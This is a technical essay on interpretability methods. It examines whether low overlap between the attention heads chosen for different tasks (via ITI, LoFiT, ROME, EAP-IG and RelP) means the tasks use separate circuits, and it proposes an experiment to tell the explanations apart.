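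Researchers often conclude that the chosen heads are responsible for a behavior if editing them changes it as expected. Wang and Veitch's experiment undercuts this reasoning. Their selected heads clearly beat random ones when edited with the vectors from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), but often lost that advantage on written answers with trained vectors.

The ITI comparison may have been unfair to the random heads. ITI ranks heads and computes their vectors from the same activations. If a probe on a head's activations separates true from false answers poorly, that head's vector is probably noisy too, so the selected heads get better vectors than the random ones. Training the vectors instead gives every head one that suits it.

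Wang and Veitch also point out that "localization" has several senses. In the weakest, a behavior is localized in some heads if editing them can change it. In the strongest, those heads are the only ones that matter, or are at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires the strong sense. Inferring separate circuitry from low overlap also requires it, because a behavior that doesn't need the heads selected for it may depend on the same heads as the other behavior.

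Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar mismatch in feed-forward (MLP) layers. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and located each fact with Causal Tracing. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92%, which fell to 0.1% when the researchers added noise to the tokens naming the Space Needle. They then copied the original outputs of a few neighboring MLP layers into the noisy run and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

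Next they used ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. They did this at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edit success and the tracing result should rise together. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

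ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, which left little variation in edit success for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

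They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit in another layer can override what is stored. Their experiments cover MLP layers and short factual prompts, not attention heads. If heads behave similarly, the best heads to edit for two tasks could differ even if the model uses the same heads for both.

### One task, two methods, different circuits

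LoFiT picks about the same heads when it runs twice with different random seeds, but a different method might not pick them. Li and Subramani compared two methods that estimate how much the model's answer depends on each component. Both multiply the difference between a component's outputs on a normal prompt and an altered one by a gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in that output. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, while RelP computes it once, on the altered prompt, and treats all attention weights as fixed.

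Their circuits for the same task overlap less (average Jaccard index 0.23) than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks (0.56), and their scores are only weakly correlated (mean rank correlation 0.36).

The two methods disagree partly on which type of component to include. For the sentence task in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit, while attention heads make up 81% of the RelP circuit, so the Jaccard index of the two circuits can't exceed about 0.15, whichever heads the methods choose. The many MLP blocks in Gemma's circuits also inflate the 0.56 overlap between different tasks.

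The two Llama-3.2-3B models give a fairer comparison, because both methods' circuits there mix heads and MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task have Jaccard indices of 0.15 to 0.45, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks average 0.35 to 0.38. Changing the method alters the circuit about as much as changing the task does.

The methods' designs may explain some of this. RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it gives a head no credit for changing where later heads attend. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium work mainly by reducing later heads' attention to certain tokens, so RelP would tend to underrate such heads. A low overlap between two tasks under RelP could mean that the tasks use different heads to write the answer but share the heads that direct attention.

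Even two versions of one method can give different results. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG to correct a flaw in EAP, an older method that measures the gradient only on the normal prompt. If the answer barely responds to small changes there, EAP gives a component a score near zero even when a large change would matter. In one test on GPT-2 Small, the verb had to agree with the subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP's circuit failed completely until it had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP underrated the connection from the input words to the first MLP block. EAP-IG scored that connection highly and avoided the failure.

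### Different heads, same effect

Suppose two heads, A and B, both help with two tasks. In this invented example, strengthening A improves the answers on the first task by 1.00 per unit of scaling, and strengthening B improves them by 0.95. On the second task, the numbers are reversed. A method that keeps only the best head picks A for the first task and B for the second. The overlap is zero, although the model uses both heads in both tasks and swapping them would reduce the benefit by only 5%. Repeating the selection on new examples might not reveal this, because a small but consistent advantage produces the same choice every time.

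Constant offsets leave even more room for substitution. In Llama 2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each head can write to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. Together, 32 heads have 32 × 128 = 4,096 offset values, so if they write to different parts of the stream, their combined offsets can push it in any direction. Two such sets with no heads in common could therefore have almost the same effect. This is only approximate, because the heads act at different layers and later layers transform what earlier heads write. An edit may not need the full range of directions, since a single head was sometimes enough in Wang and Veitch's tests.

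In Llama 2-7B, the CLUTRR offsets that favor family words belong to heads in four different layers (19, 22, 30 and 31), which shows that several heads do similar work. "Father" was among the top words for two of these heads, and "brother" for three. If a second run had selected four other heads in similar layers, their offsets might have favored the same words.

Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits can reproduce a model's behavior on one task equally well. They expect a circuit to be nearly unique only if it is also complete, meaning that it includes every component that matters, even those that make the answers worse. A set whose size is set at 3% of the heads is unlikely to be complete.

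### When low overlap does indicate separate circuits

Hanna and colleagues also tested how well overlap predicts whether two tasks share a mechanism, using nine simple tasks in GPT-2 Small, such as completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They then ran that circuit on the other tasks, replacing all activations outside it with those from a prompt that has a different answer. A circuit is faithful to a task if the model still behaves normally after this replacement.

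Very high or very low overlap between two tasks' circuits helped predict whether each circuit could do the other task. The Jaccard index of the circuits' components had a correlation of 0.86 with cross-task faithfulness. For most pairs of unrelated tasks, the Jaccard index of the circuits' connections was only 0.05 to 0.15, and each circuit failed almost completely on the other task. So very low overlap between whole circuits is good evidence that one task's circuit can't do the other task.

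In the middle range, overlap was a poor guide to whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuit for naming countries and the circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had a component overlap of 0.58. On a scale where 1 matches the task's own circuit, the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the difference. The circuits for two variants of a task that involves completing a range of years had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task.

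This experiment supports inferring separate circuitry from low overlap, but only for circuits known to be sufficient for their own tasks. A set of 32 heads chosen for editing usually can't perform its task without the rest of the model. Almost every pair of circuits had a component overlap of about 0.25 or more, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that share almost no components. A circuit may also fail on another task because it lacks one essential connection, as in the verb-agreement example, even if the two tasks otherwise use the same mechanism.

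### One head, several directions

Two tasks can share heads without sharing a mechanism, because a head can write different signals in different directions. For example, truthfulness and sycophancy share about ten heads in Gemma-3-4B, but the edits to those heads that change one behavior are nearly unrelated to the edits that change the other. A count of shared heads can therefore overstate or understate how much two tasks have in common.

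Li and Subramani tried to separate such signals in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They built each task's circuit from these directions in the residual stream instead of from heads and MLP blocks. On the multiple-choice color task and the two sets of science questions, removing a task's own directions reduced accuracy by 55% to 72%, while removing another task's directions reduced it by 26% to 31%. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks showed no such difference on average.

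Two tasks can therefore use nearly the same components but partly different directions. This is indirect evidence about heads, because the residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier components. The autoencoders also left as much as 53% of the variance unexplained in one layer, and the experiment did not remove the unexplained part.

Li and Subramani's results for the sentence task show that overlap can be low even between examples of a single task. Removing the 256 directions shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's highest-scoring 10% of directions reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared directions represent the wording of the template, while the directions that pick out the name vary between examples. Some of the extra damage could come from the second removal covering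 at least four times as many directions. Still, two sentences that differ only in their names and details probably don't need different mechanisms.

### Why random heads often fail

However, selected heads often do clearly better than random ones, which suggests that the choice of heads matters. This was true of LoFiT's heads for TruthfulQA in Llama 2-7B, and of the eight heads that Gupta and colleagues restored to undo the effect of misleading hints.

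The experiment with hints is better evidence than LoFiT about which heads the model normally uses. Gupta and colleagues trained nothing and only restored the heads' own earlier activations, so random heads could not be trained to produce the same effect. In LoFiT, random heads receive trained offsets and recover most of the gain. They still do worse than the chosen heads, which shows that some heads are easier to edit than others, but not that the model normally relies on those heads.

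Comparing a set with random heads is also a weak test of whether the set is unique. There are more than 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 32 heads from 1,024. A handful of random draws shows how well a typical set works but is unlikely to include the best alternative. Running the selection again with the first set's heads excluded can find a strong alternative. If the second set works nearly as well, the task has at least two good sets with no heads in common, and low overlap with another task's set would be unsurprising.

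### An experiment to separate the explanations

TruthfulQA and MQuAKE would be good tasks for a combined test, because their LoFiT sets overlap little and both tasks lose accuracy when they use heads selected for another task. A researcher could select heads for each task with two methods, LoFiT's scaling norm and activation patching, which estimates which heads the model uses. With each method, the researcher could repeat the selection on a second sample to measure how much two sets for the same task overlap, then select again with the first set excluded to get an alternative set.

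Three measurements would then be needed:

- **Swap:** train offsets for each task on its own heads, the other task's heads, the alternative set, and random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.
- **Ablation:** replace the outputs of each head set with their averages and measure the damage to both tasks. Ablating only attention heads avoids the problem of circuits that contain most of the MLP blocks.
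- **Directions:** compare the vectors Wv that the trained offsets v add to the residual stream. The offsets themselves aren't comparable between heads, because each head has its own coordinates.

The main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Swap | Ablation | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Own heads clearly beat borrowed heads and the alternative set | Each set mainly damages its own task | Differ between tasks |
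| Redundant heads | The alternative set works about as well as the task's own heads | Removing one set does little damage, while removing it together with the alternative does much more | Similar for different sets trained on one task |
| Shared mechanism that selection missed | Borrowed heads work well | Either set damages both tasks | Similar between tasks |
| Shared heads that carry separate signals | Borrowed heads work with new offsets | Either set damages both tasks | Differ between tasks |

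These explanations can also be true together, for instance if some heads are redundant and others are specific to one task. If the results suggest separate mechanisms under only one of the two selection methods, the low overlap probably reflects how that method ranks heads. The swaps need about 22 short training runs per random seed: 12 for the selected and alternative sets, and 10 for five random sets per task. Yin and colleagues ran their LoFiT training on a single 48 GB graphics card, so a small research group could run this experiment.
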